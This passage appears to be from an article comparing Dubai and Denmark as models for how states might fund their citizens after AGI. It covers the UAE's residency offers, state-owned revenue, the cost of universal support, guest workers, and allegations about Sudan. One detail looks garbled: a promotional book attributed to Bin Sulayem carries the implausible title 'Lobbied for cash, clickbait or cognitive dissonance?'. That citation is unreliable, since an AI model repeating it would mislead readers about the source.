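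Like Panama, the UAE competes for pensioners. It offers five-year visas to retirees aged 55 or over who have about 1 million dirhams in property or savings, or a comfortable pension.

Poorer residents may benefit a little from the effort to please richer ones. Bin Sulayem's *Lobbied for cash, clickbait or cognitive dissonance?*, a promotional account of Dubai, attributes the city's appeal partly to its low taxes, churches, temples and licensed bars. A Filipino cleaner can attend the same church as a British banker. But rich newcomers have little reason to demand higher wages for cleaners, and they push up rents.

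### Dubai or Denmark?

The economist Sam Hammond, who wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* with Bullock and Krier, has suggested that states after AGI may look more like Dubai than Denmark. In an interview with Forethought, a research group, he discusses the UAE as a preview of government after scarcity and also discusses whether social democracy depends on twentieth-century technology. He told the Center for Humane Technology that a technological change as large as industrialization should bring equally large institutional changes.

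The comparison is useful because Dubai's government raises money without taxing personal income. Denmark pays for its welfare state largely by taxing people who work, while Dubai's government owns large businesses, including the airline Emirates. A state that owned AI companies could support its citizens in a similar way.

But a state can be generous to a tenth of its population much more easily than to everyone. Spending $40,000 a year on each of the UAE's roughly 1.1 million citizens would cost about $44 billion, while doing the same for all 11.3 million residents would cost about $450 billion, most of what the country produces in a year. Dubai also depends on the work of people it excludes. When Hammond's interviewer raised the conditions of guest workers, Hammond replied that the UAE treats them better than other Gulf states do.

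Robots might remove this objection. If machines did the work that migrants do now, a rich state would not need an underclass and could perhaps afford to support everyone. But Gulf rulers would also lose one of their reasons for looking after citizens, because they would no longer need a loyal minority to help them run a country where most residents are foreigners.

Another objection, from a listener's comment on the interview, is that the UAE is probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan. The UAE denies this. If the charge is true, the UAE is an example of a government that is generous to its own citizens and still does terrible harm to people elsewhere.

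Denmark would also start from a different position, because Danes already have citizenship and votes. Gulf rulers decided who would be a citizen as the oil money was arriving, and they could keep the number small. A Danish government that wanted Dubai's arrangement would have to take rights away from people who could vote it out. Kuwait's government did revoke citizenship, beginning with people who had few powerful friends, but the campaign grew to its present size only after the emir dismissed parliament.
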